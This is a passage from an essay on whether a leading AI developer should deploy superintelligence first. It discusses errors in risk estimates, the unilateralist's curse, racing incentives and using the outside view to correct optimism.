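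Two moderate errors can reverse the leader's decision. Suppose a and b are really both 40% and s is 50%. The leader should act only if a is below 25%, so it should wait. But if it thinks a is 25% and b is 60%, it calculates a threshold of 43% and acts. This raises the real risk to 52%, compared with 40% if it had waited. If several developers could act, the one with the largest error is more likely to go first, an effect known as the unilateralist's curse.

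The leader may also want the rewards of being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe hurts the winner and the losers equally, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out when each player decides whether to wait. The players deploy early "as if the risk were not there". For example, a leader that expects a 30% chance of catastrophe whoever deploys first has no safety reason to deploy first, but it still has a selfish reason, which would be just as strong if the chance were 60%. Such a leader will find it convenient to believe that its rivals are more dangerous.

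A leader could correct for this by taking the outside view, which means judging a plan by how similar efforts have turned out instead of by its details. Dai quotes Yudkowsky's own advice to prefer the outside view for familiar kinds of problems where people are usually too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common. The leader could estimate a partly from how often its own precautions have failed without its noticing, as one of Anthropic's filters did for eleven months. It could estimate b partly from how past fears about rivals turned out, including the American forecasts about a Chinese bomb.

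Neither record is close enough to superintelligence to give a precise figure. The leader could also ask people with nothing to gain from its success to make the estimates, but they would need access to its secrets and time to study them. A leader that believes followers are only weeks behind will be reluctant to provide either.
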